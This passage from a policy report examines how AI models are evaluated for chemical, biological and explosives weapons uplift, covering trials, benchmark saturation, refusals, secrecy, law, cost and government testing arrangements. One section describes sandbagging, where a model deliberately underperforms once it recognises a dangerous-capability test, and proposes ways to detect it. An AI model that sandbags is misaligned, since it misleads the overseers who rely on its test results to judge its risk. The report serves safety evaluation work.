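Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's work and should not aim for statistical significance. That approach is sensible for a ten-person pilot and produced useful findings, but a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold needs some idea of the size of the effect, which descriptions alone won't provide. In the longer term, the researchers propose running a few large studies to find out where AI helps, then building inexpensive tests of those points for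 later models.

Researchers do not share a definition of uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the evaluation of advanced AI has virtually no established standards. It contrasts a RAND definition, which covers any gain in human performance from AI, with one from Britain's AISI, which concerns harmful tasks. Under RAND's definition, someone who uses AI to grow harmless cells faster has received uplift, even if they are no closer to a weapon.

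### Choosing harmless tasks for each weapon

The trial by Hong and colleagues modelled work with viruses, so it is mainly relevant to the class that developers already test most. Participants in the Los Alamos pilot worked with bacteria, so that pilot is more relevant to non-transmissible biological agents, but ten participants are too few to support a conclusion about these agents.

There seems to be no public laboratory trial of this kind for chemical weapons or explosives. The closest evidence for chemistry is Amazon's graded plans and DualChem's human results, both of which come from work on paper. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* includes a human uplift study for biology but relies on WMDP-Chem for chemistry. Reflection acknowledges that a higher score on that test doesn't by itself demonstrate operational capability. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025),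 a review of AI in chemistry, extends concerns from studies of biological risk to chemistry by analogy. The proxy problem therefore affects the research literature as well as companies' thresholds.

Romero-Severson and colleagues offer five criteria that chemists could use to choose a surrogate task:

- It must be safe, even if a beginner makes a likely mistake.
- Few people should be able to finish it without AI.
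- It should resemble work that the attacker in question would do.
- It should divide into segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next.
- Its results should come from measurements, with little room for an observer's opinion.

The safety requirement is harder to meet in chemistry, because a beginner's mistake in an ordinary synthesis can cause a fire or release a harmful gas. Evaluators could keep to mild procedures under close supervision, but the task would then be less like dangerous work. The requirement is even harder to meet for explosives, because a safe task has to remove the property that makes the work dangerous. Doing that task well does not show how someone would cope with the danger.

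The task should be hard enough that few people finish it without AI, but not so hard that almost nobody finishes it with AI. If most of the internet group succeeds, AI has little room to add anything, which was a problem at Los Alamos. If almost nobody succeeds in either group, the trial can't detect a benefit, as Hong and colleagues found. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, nearly all participants also failed the harder attack exercises, with or without AI. A chemistry team could run small pilots and adjust the task until perhaps a quarter of the people without AI could finish it.

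For toxins, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest measuring how much of a harmless substitute participants produce. Measuring the amount gives more information than recording a pass or fail, so the trial would need fewer participants.

### Can words replace practice?

Laboratory trials matter partly because of a dispute about tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by practice and hard to put into words. If making a weapon depends on such skill, a chatbot that supplies only words may offer limited help.

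*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Somatic knowledge is bodily skill, such as handling an instrument well. Weak tacit knowledge consists of tricks that people could write down but usually don't. Communal knowledge comes from combining several fields of expertise. The paper predicts that AI assistants will help with unwritten tricks and with combining fields, but will do little for bodily skill.

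Brent and McKelvey (2025), in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that developers should stop relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011 without formal scientific training. They use the case to identify what a technical project needs to succeed, and argue that a language model can put those elements into words. They then talked with three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus. From this they conclude that models can already guide a motivated user to a biological weapon.

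The Norwegian case is good evidence that a determined amateur can sometimes learn difficult practical work from written sources. But it doesn't show how often this happens, because people who tried and gave up leave fewer records. It also isn't evidence of AI uplift, since the perpetrator had no chatbot.

Brent and McKelvey need a further step to apply the explosives case to viruses. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post about their paper, they consider the bomber's work more complex than ordinary laboratory work with animal viruses. Even if they are right, doing a more complex job in one field doesn't prove that the same person could do a simpler job in another. Hersman and Nelson argue that making sarin and making a virus are too different for one test to cover both. If so, an explosives case can't settle what an amateur could do with a virus either.

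Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay published by the Golden Gate Institute for AI, that a trace of contamination is usually negligible in chemistry but can multiply in biology. A single bacterium that divides every half hour would have about a million descendants after ten hours. A reader with laboratory experience replied that the essay exaggerates, and that basic coordination and first-year college knowledge are enough for most such work.

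The trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports each side. They had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on hands-on skill, yet 55.3% of the internet group managed it without a teacher, which favours Brent and McKelvey. But the participants had newer models than the ones Brent and McKelvey questioned, and still rarely completed the core sequence. A model's accurate answers to an expert are therefore weak evidence that a beginner could act on them.

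Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that tacit knowledge is more than tips that someone could write down. Teams and organisations hold some of it, and it can disappear when a team breaks up. She describes a Soviet plant that received detailed instructions and samples for an anthrax weapon and still needed five years to produce it. Scientists from the original institute had to work alongside staff at the plant, and adapting the process to the new site took three more years of experiments.

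That example is more relevant than the Norwegian bomb because it concerns a non-transmissible agent. But the Soviet Union wanted industrial production, and a small group might settle for much less. Adapting a procedure to local conditions is also a kind of troubleshooting, and an AI model might help experts with that more than it helps beginners. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that AI may help experts find problems but thinks they would still have to do the experiments.

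*Biotechnology*, an article for the defence association AFCEA, states that expertise with smallpox does not transfer to another virus. If that is right, a model's usefulness with one virus may be a poor guide to its usefulness with another, let alone with anthrax.

Ho and Berg take a middle position. They wrote in June 2025 that existing tests largely failed to measure two physical obstacles, bodily skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Despite these gaps, they thought Anthropic was largely right to add protections to Claude Opus 4, because the tests could not rule out serious help. They also suspect sceptics overstate the importance of bodily skill. The later laboratory trials measure some of that skill, but they do not measure access to a laboratory, since both research teams gave participants equipment and materials.

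Harmless laboratory work overstates the risk if an attacker could never obtain a suitable laboratory, and understates it if a real attacker would persist for much longer than eight weeks. Nobody has measured either error for chemical weapons or explosives.

### When questions stop being informative

Most developers will keep relying on question sets between laboratory trials, and strong models now answer many of the questions correctly. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study published in August, examined this saturation one question at a time.

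They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each model. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The information that a question gives about ability is a²p(1 − p). This is greatest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. If two questions have the same a, one that a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly gives about 25 times as much information as one it has a 99% chance of answering correctly.

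Ellison and colleagues found that many biology questions no longer help to tell models apart, but a set of difficult ones still does. Recent models have improved most on difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real risks. Someone who looked only at the total score could miss this. Suppose every strong model correctly answers the same 80 of 100 questions, and a new model answers 15 of the other 20 correctly, up from 5. The total rises only from 85 to 95, although the score on the questions that still distinguish models has tripled.

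Evaluators therefore don't have to discard a saturated test. They can keep the informative questions and write new ones of similar difficulty. The RAND study covers biology, but chemists could analyse WMDP-Chem in the same way. But if only 20 difficult questions remained, the new score would be too imprecise to distinguish similar models.

### Refusals and awareness of being tested

A score can also be too low because the model refuses questions it could answer. If evaluators count refusals as wrong answers, a model that could answer 80% of the questions but refuses 30% of them at random will score 56%. Counting the refusals as correct, as OpenAI does for its upper limit, would give 86%. Leaving them out would give the correct 80%, but only because this model refuses at random. Real models probably refuse the most dangerous questions more often, so the questions they answer are not a fair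 sample.

Refusals also distort comparisons between weapons. Suppose a model could answer 75% of the questions on both explosives and chemical weapons, but refused about 80% of those on explosives and a third of those on chemical weapons, the rates in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot. If its refusals were random and counted as wrong, it would score 15% on explosives and 50% on chemical weapons. An evaluator might conclude that it knew much less about explosives.

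Testing a version without refusals reduces this error. Switching off the filters around a model may not be enough, however, because developers also train the models themselves to refuse. Hong and colleagues gave participants models without safety filters, but any remaining trained refusals could have reduced the help they received. SecureBio found blind spots on dual-use topics in models that it tested before release. An evaluator who finds such a gap must determine whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it.

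A model may also answer badly without openly refusing, which researchers call sandbagging when it is deliberate. A model might sandbag when it recognises a test of dangerous abilities, for instance because training has taught it to avoid appearing dangerous. Its answers would look like honest mistakes, and counting refusals would not reveal the sandbagging.

To check whether a test understates a model's ability, evaluators could ask for the same knowledge once in an obvious weapons test and once in what looks like routine technical work, then compare the scores. A large gap would suggest that the setting affects the answers. Evaluators could also use item response theory to look for unexpected errors, since a model that solves the hardest questions should rarely fail the easiest ones. If it often does, and mainly on sensitive subjects, its total score probably understates its ability.

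Surrogate tasks reduce both problems, because a model is less likely to refuse a question about an ordinary synthesis or to recognise it as a weapons test. Evaluators could also use scores on these harmless tasks to check the weapons results. If a model explains failed experiments well in everyday chemistry but does badly on similar questions in a restricted weapons test, evaluators should investigate before accepting the lower score.

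## Secrecy, law, expertise and cost

Some of the most realistic tests would require information that governments keep secret or materials that the law restricts. They would also need specialists who are hard to find and expensive to hire. These obstacles affect tests for the three classes of weapon to different degrees, and evaluators can avoid some of them by choosing a different kind of test.

### Classified threats and private conversations

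Hersman and Nelson argue that AI companies lack classified intelligence about the states and groups that pose a threat, while governments lack detailed knowledge of the models and the companies' data on suspicious users. They suggest that the lack of classified intelligence is probably one reason AI companies have retreated from safety commitments, but they offer no evidence.

An evaluator doesn't need classified information to test whether a model can explain a failed experiment. Classified information is more useful for deciding which tasks to test and what score should cause alarm, though how useful depends on the attacker. Gupta and colleagues based the imaginary attackers in Amazon's study on real ones, and public records are a reasonable basis for modelling a lone amateur. Outsiders would find it much harder to guess where a state weapons programme is stuck. Lack of access to intelligence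 therefore probably affects evaluations for chemical weapons and agents such as anthrax most, because states have run programmes for both. It affects evaluations for explosives least, although police and bomb-disposal units may know about a new kind of device long before the public does.

Nuclear weapons provide the best example of a company and a government working around this problem. In 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of warning signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones, at a classification level that let them share it with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically.

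The NNSA and Anthropic still had to test the classifier without the NNSA revealing secrets or Anthropic revealing what its users had typed. They used more than 300 invented prompts to protect users' privacy, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, raised no false alarms and classified 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

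Those three figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were worrying, so only about 80 were harmless if there were 300 in total. With so few, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 4% of harmless conversations even though the test produced none. False alarms did occur once Anthropic applied the classifier to real users, when events in the Middle East led people to discuss news about nuclear weapons. A further step, reviewing several flagged conversations together, showed that these were harmless.

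A government agency could write a similar list of warning signs for chemical weapons, but classification would be harder because so many people ask about toxic chemicals for ordinary reasons. The classifier is a safeguard, so its accuracy doesn't show what Claude can do. The year of red-teaming came closer to a capability evaluation, but Anthropic's account gives no results from it.

### Publishing a test or keeping it secret

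A set of realistic weapons questions can be an information hazard because it shows what specialists think an attacker would need to know. EBRC's *NIST AISI RFI* (2024), a response to the US government from a consortium of engineering biologists, urged care over the hazards of developing and distributing such datasets. The danger is probably greatest for chemical weapons and dangerous biological agents, where good questions draw on knowledge that few people have. A question about explosives is less likely to reveal something new. But an attacker could use a public ranking of how readily chatbots answer terrorists' questions to choose which one to try.

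Publication also spoils a test for later use, because the questions and answers can end up in models' training data. Suppose a model would normally score 50% but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions. It will score 60%, and the score alone does not show that memorisation added 10 percentage points. This contamination affects tests for all three classes equally.

If the questions stay secret, though, outsiders can't check whether they are any good. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on biological tests proposes a compromise with three levels of disclosure:

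| Who gets the information | Examples |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, participants' backgrounds, harmless sample tasks, main findings and limitations |
| Trusted experts, companies and agencies | Full threat scenarios, detailed methods and detailed interpretation of results |
| Only those responsible for dealing with the risk | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private question sets |

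The level can change with the result. The Forum would withhold a model's name, for example, if publishing it would point attackers to a serious weakness that the developer hasn't fixed.

Some of the experts the Forum consulted want more disclosure when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. The details are less likely to help an attacker if the claim is true, and outsiders need them to judge whether the claim is sound. Anthropic and OpenAI make such claims when they place their strongest models below their upper thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. On this view, the two companies should disclose more about chemistry than they do.

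### What STREAM asks developers to report

A reporting standard can help readers judge a test without seeing all of it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, which its designers wrote with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and nonprofits. They ask a developer to explain:

- which threat the test concerns, and what result would show that a model has or lacks the ability
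- how many questions there are, who wrote them and how the answers were marked
- which version of the model took the test, with which safeguards active
- how the model scored, with the margin of error
- how people scored on the same test, or why a human comparison isn't feasible
- what the developer concluded, and what evidence would have changed its mind.

The standard also asks for a sample question and answer. A developer can black out the hazardous parts, as long as readers can still see how difficult the task is. The developer can show other sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement about them. Readers then have to trust the independent body, but they no longer have to rely on the developer alone.

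*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, comparing them on 23 criteria. All three researchers had helped write the standard. At least one report partly met each of 16 criteria, but none met any of the other seven. For instance, none gave a sample question or specified what result would have disproved the developer's conclusion. The reports date from spring 2025, and newer ones may do better.

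One of their examples shows why such details matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test that asked them to pick one correct answer from a list. When SecureBio had them find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who didn't know about the change of format could have concluded from OpenAI's scores that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

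STREAM assesses how well a developer reports a test, so a thorough report of a poor test can still score highly. Its first version also covers only benchmarks, so it doesn't fully apply to Anthropic's three chemists or Amazon's written plans, which are among the few sources of evidence on chemical weapons. It doesn't cover explosives either, although its designers say that extending it to other fields would be fairly simple. Most of the criteria would need no change, because the number of questions and the margin of error matter for any weapon. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, gives less specific advice for any field, such as stating what a test is for and documenting its data and methods.

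### What the law forbids and where it is unclear

The law is strictest about materials. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making or holding chemical weapons and helping anyone else to do so. It also lets countries use the chemicals on its most restrictive list only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and in limited amounts. Evaluators working with these chemicals would need to do so within a national system of permits and inspections. These limits don't apply to written questions, which involve no chemicals. The ban on helping others could in theory extend to information, but applying it to people who test a model in order to prevent attacks would be a strange reading.

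The rules on dangerous pathogens have a similar effect. Under the US select agent regulations, a laboratory must register with the government before it possesses listed organisms and toxins, which include the anthrax bacterium and ricin, and the people who handle them must pass a security check. The regulations exclude some weakened strains, and they don't apply to a trial with harmless bacteria, like the one at Los Alamos. These controls therefore affect evaluations of non-transmissible agents most, but only if evaluators use the listed agents themselves.

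Export controls are less clear because they cover know-how as well as goods. The US Export Administration Regulations restrict some technology related to chemical and biological weapons, and showing it to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. The regulations exempt published information and research that scientists intend to publish, but a question set that evaluators keep secret for safety may not qualify. Whether a question or answer counts as controlled technology depends on how specific it is. An international team would have to determine whether its most sensitive chemistry questions are controlled before sharing them.

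Governments can also restrict access to the models themselves. In June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company complied by disabling both models for all customers, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave permission to restore them around the start of July. Evaluators who used the models as ordinary customers would have lost access in the meantime, whatever weapon they were studying.

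For explosives, the greater legal risk comes from collecting information. Section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or record information likely to be useful to a terrorist, or to view it online. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the person planned to use it. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and the act lists journalism and academic research as examples, but not safety testing by a company or charity. The list isn't exhaustive, so such testing may well qualify, but an evaluator would have to rely on that defence and might not want to be the first to do so.

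US federal law is less restrictive for evaluators. Its offence of distributing information about explosives or weapons of mass destruction applies only if the distributor intends the information to be used for a violent federal crime, or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. An evaluator who shares results securely with a developer would normally have no such intent or knowledge.

Uncertainty about the law can discourage people from running a test even where no law forbids it. According to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, the US Department of Homeland Security recommended in a 2024 report common guidance on which information about AI and weapons is classified, and "safe harbor" arrangements for reporting problems. These recommendations did not change the law. Written permission from a government for a specific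 test would be more useful, especially for explosives in Britain.

### What one chemical study takes

The chemical part of Amazon's study shows how much work a human trial can involve. Forty-five people wrote one plan without the model and a revised one with it, and 92 others wrote one plan each, for a total of 182 plans. Experts reviewed each plan four to six times, so the chemical part alone needed between 728 and 1,092 reviews.

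Technical specialists wrote two or three of the reviews of each plan. The study had 12 chemistry specialists, so each would have read about 30 to 45 plans if they divided the work equally.

Gupta and colleagues don't publish a budget. If a review takes two hours and an expert charges $150 an hour, a rate assumed here for illustration, the reviews would cost between about $218,000 and $328,000. The developer would also have to pay 137 participants and the staff who recruited them. Amazon invited more than 7,000 people to the whole study, about 13 for each plan-writer whose work the researchers could use. At that ratio, a chemical study of the same size would need about 1,800 invitations.

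A developer might release several models a year, and repeating all this for each one would be hard to justify. The developer could save money by reusing the 92 plans that people wrote without the model. It would then need only about 45 new plans and between 180 and 270 reviews to measure how much a new model helps people plan from scratch. But the old plans would become a worse comparison as search engines improved, and new reviewers might mark more strictly than the old ones. The developer could check for stricter marking by mixing some of the old plans in with the new.

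Gupta and colleagues also suggest that AI systems could produce preliminary scores for human experts to check. That would cut the cost further, but a model might favour plans written with the help of a similar model, which would bias the study's central comparison between plans written with and without AI help.

Separate suites can share some experts, which limits the added cost. In Amazon's study, 32 specialists in how attackers operate worked across all four fields. The radiological and nuclear panels also had many members in common, which probably explains why the study filled 78 places (46 technical and 32 operational) with 67 experts. Chemistry and biology each needed 12 technical experts of their own. An explosives suite would also need a new technical panel, but it could share the operational one.

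Experts are easiest to find for biology, since several organisations already specialise in testing models for biological risks. For chemistry, Amazon accepted people who had finished or nearly finished a relevant doctorate, as well as people with experience of chemical weapons. This makes recruitment easier, but an organic chemist who has never studied weapons might misjudge how practical a plan is.

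Getting expert help is probably the biggest obstacle to evaluating explosives risks. Many of the people with recent experience work for the police or the armed forces and may not be free to advise a company. The Homeland Security report found that AI companies had "inconsistent access" to experts even on chemical and biological threats. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office that wrote it, told FedScoop that the companies wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job". Companies have gained a lot of experience since 2024, though much more in biology than in chemistry or explosives.

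### Arrangements that already exist

Governments and companies have tried several ways of sharing this work. In the United States, the main government tester is a centre called CAISSI, known until recently as CAISI and before that as the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, experts from across government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

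These arrangements already provide much of what Hersman and Nelson ask for, but companies take part by choice. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with the American and British institutes as voluntary. A 2026 presidential order set up a framework for vetting the most advanced models for up to a month before release, and the Associated Press reports that it is also voluntary.

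CAISSI's agreement with Scale AI has the narrower purpose of building tests. Policy decisions remain with the government, according to FedScoop. The partners announced the agreement in February 2025 and published their first test, DualChem, 20 months later. Scale AI's head of policy, Max Fenkell, says the company could easily repeat the exercise in any field the government cares about. He has an interest in saying so, because Scale AI sells this kind of work. But a test the government holds and runs on every company's models would spread the cost, and explosives would be a sensible next subject because no developer seems likely to pay for an explosives test alone.

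Britain's AISI does more of its testing itself and already has its own private chemistry questions. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates advanced models. The British government gave it another £120 million in October 2026, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*.

In the same month, the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its first job is to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to the official text reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The lab could help against non-transmissible agents as well as pandemics, but it isn't meant to test models for chemical weapons or explosives.

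The European Union has hired contractors to support enforcement of its AI Act. The European Commission's tender notice, *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, lists five kinds of risk, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN). Explosives aren't listed. For each kind, contractors run workshops to agree on scenarios and thresholds, then build new tests that only the Commission may use. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* confirms that the group that won the CBRN contract will also assess advanced models. Its members include SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, according to SecureBio (2026).

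| Arrangement | Weapons covered | Who holds the secrets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI and CAISSI | Chemical, so far | Scale AI and the government keep the questions private | Slow to produce a first test |
| Anthropic and the NNSA | Nuclear | The NNSA keeps classified data, Anthropic keeps user data | Depends on relations between one company and the government |
| UK AISI | Chemical and biological | AISI keeps its questions private | Relies on voluntary access to models |
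| EU consortium | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | The Commission keeps the tests private | Outsiders can't check the tests |

### Hersman and Nelson's partnership

Hersman and Nelson propose combining classified intelligence with data from AI companies and other organisations, with security-cleared staff from each side working on it together. They write that this would require innovation beyond anything attempted before. That seems exaggerated, since Anthropic and the NNSA had already done something similar on a small scale. That earlier project is encouraging for their proposal, though, because it shows that a security agency and an AI company can build something useful together while each keeps most of its secrets.

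The same partnership shows how easily such an arrangement can break down. In 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, and the Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts with the company, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*. By October, Anthropic was announcing new agreements with the federal government, according to Anthropic's *Partnerships*, but these don't establish that the nuclear work continued. A dispute like this might end a test that depended on one company's cleared staff, but it wouldn't stop a public test of ordinary chemistry skills.

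Combining the two kinds of data would also let intelligence agencies see private conversations with chatbots, most of them innocent. The nuclear project avoided this by using invented prompts. Companies could also report how often users ask about chemical weapons or explosives, and how that changes over time, without handing over anyone's messages. The government could tell companies which kinds of task deserve attention without explaining how it knows. This more limited exchange would provide less detail, but it would be quicker to set up and easier for outsiders to accept.

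Another difficulty is that companies pay for many of the tests of their own models. An evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to avoid awkward questions. Current and former Amazon employees wrote the paper on the company's study with staff of Nemesys Insights, the outside assessor. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in embedding evaluators inside AI companies. Funding of this kind doesn't make the results wrong, and Amazon did publish a finding that its model gave material uplift in one field.

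EBRC suggests that independent red-teaming may better show what a real attacker could exploit, since a developer that sponsors the tests can direct testers to the areas that worry it. Independent red-teaming matters most for explosives, because a developer with no explosives threshold may never ask an outside evaluator to test its model's explosives risks.

Evaluators can protect their independence to some extent. SecureBio has a conflict-of-interest policy, chooses its own methods and controls the analysis in its public reports. Developers see these reports before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information. What a developer may remove therefore matters, as well as who paid. An evaluator that can disclose that it found a serious problem, without the hazardous details, is in a much stronger position than one that needs permission to do so.

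Government funding doesn't guarantee independence either. The Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in 2025, so the US government is a customer of the companies whose models it tests. The government has also been in open conflict with one of them. Because there are few specialists, governments and companies hire some of the same evaluators. SecureBio, for example, examined GPT-6 Astra before its release and now works for the Commission.

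A fee on developers could pay for the tests, while the government would still choose the evaluators and the weapons covered. A second government's institute could then repeat a sample of the tests to check both the evaluator and the first government. The British and American institutes already have much of what they would need to try this for chemical weapons, but they would first have to build a test for explosives.
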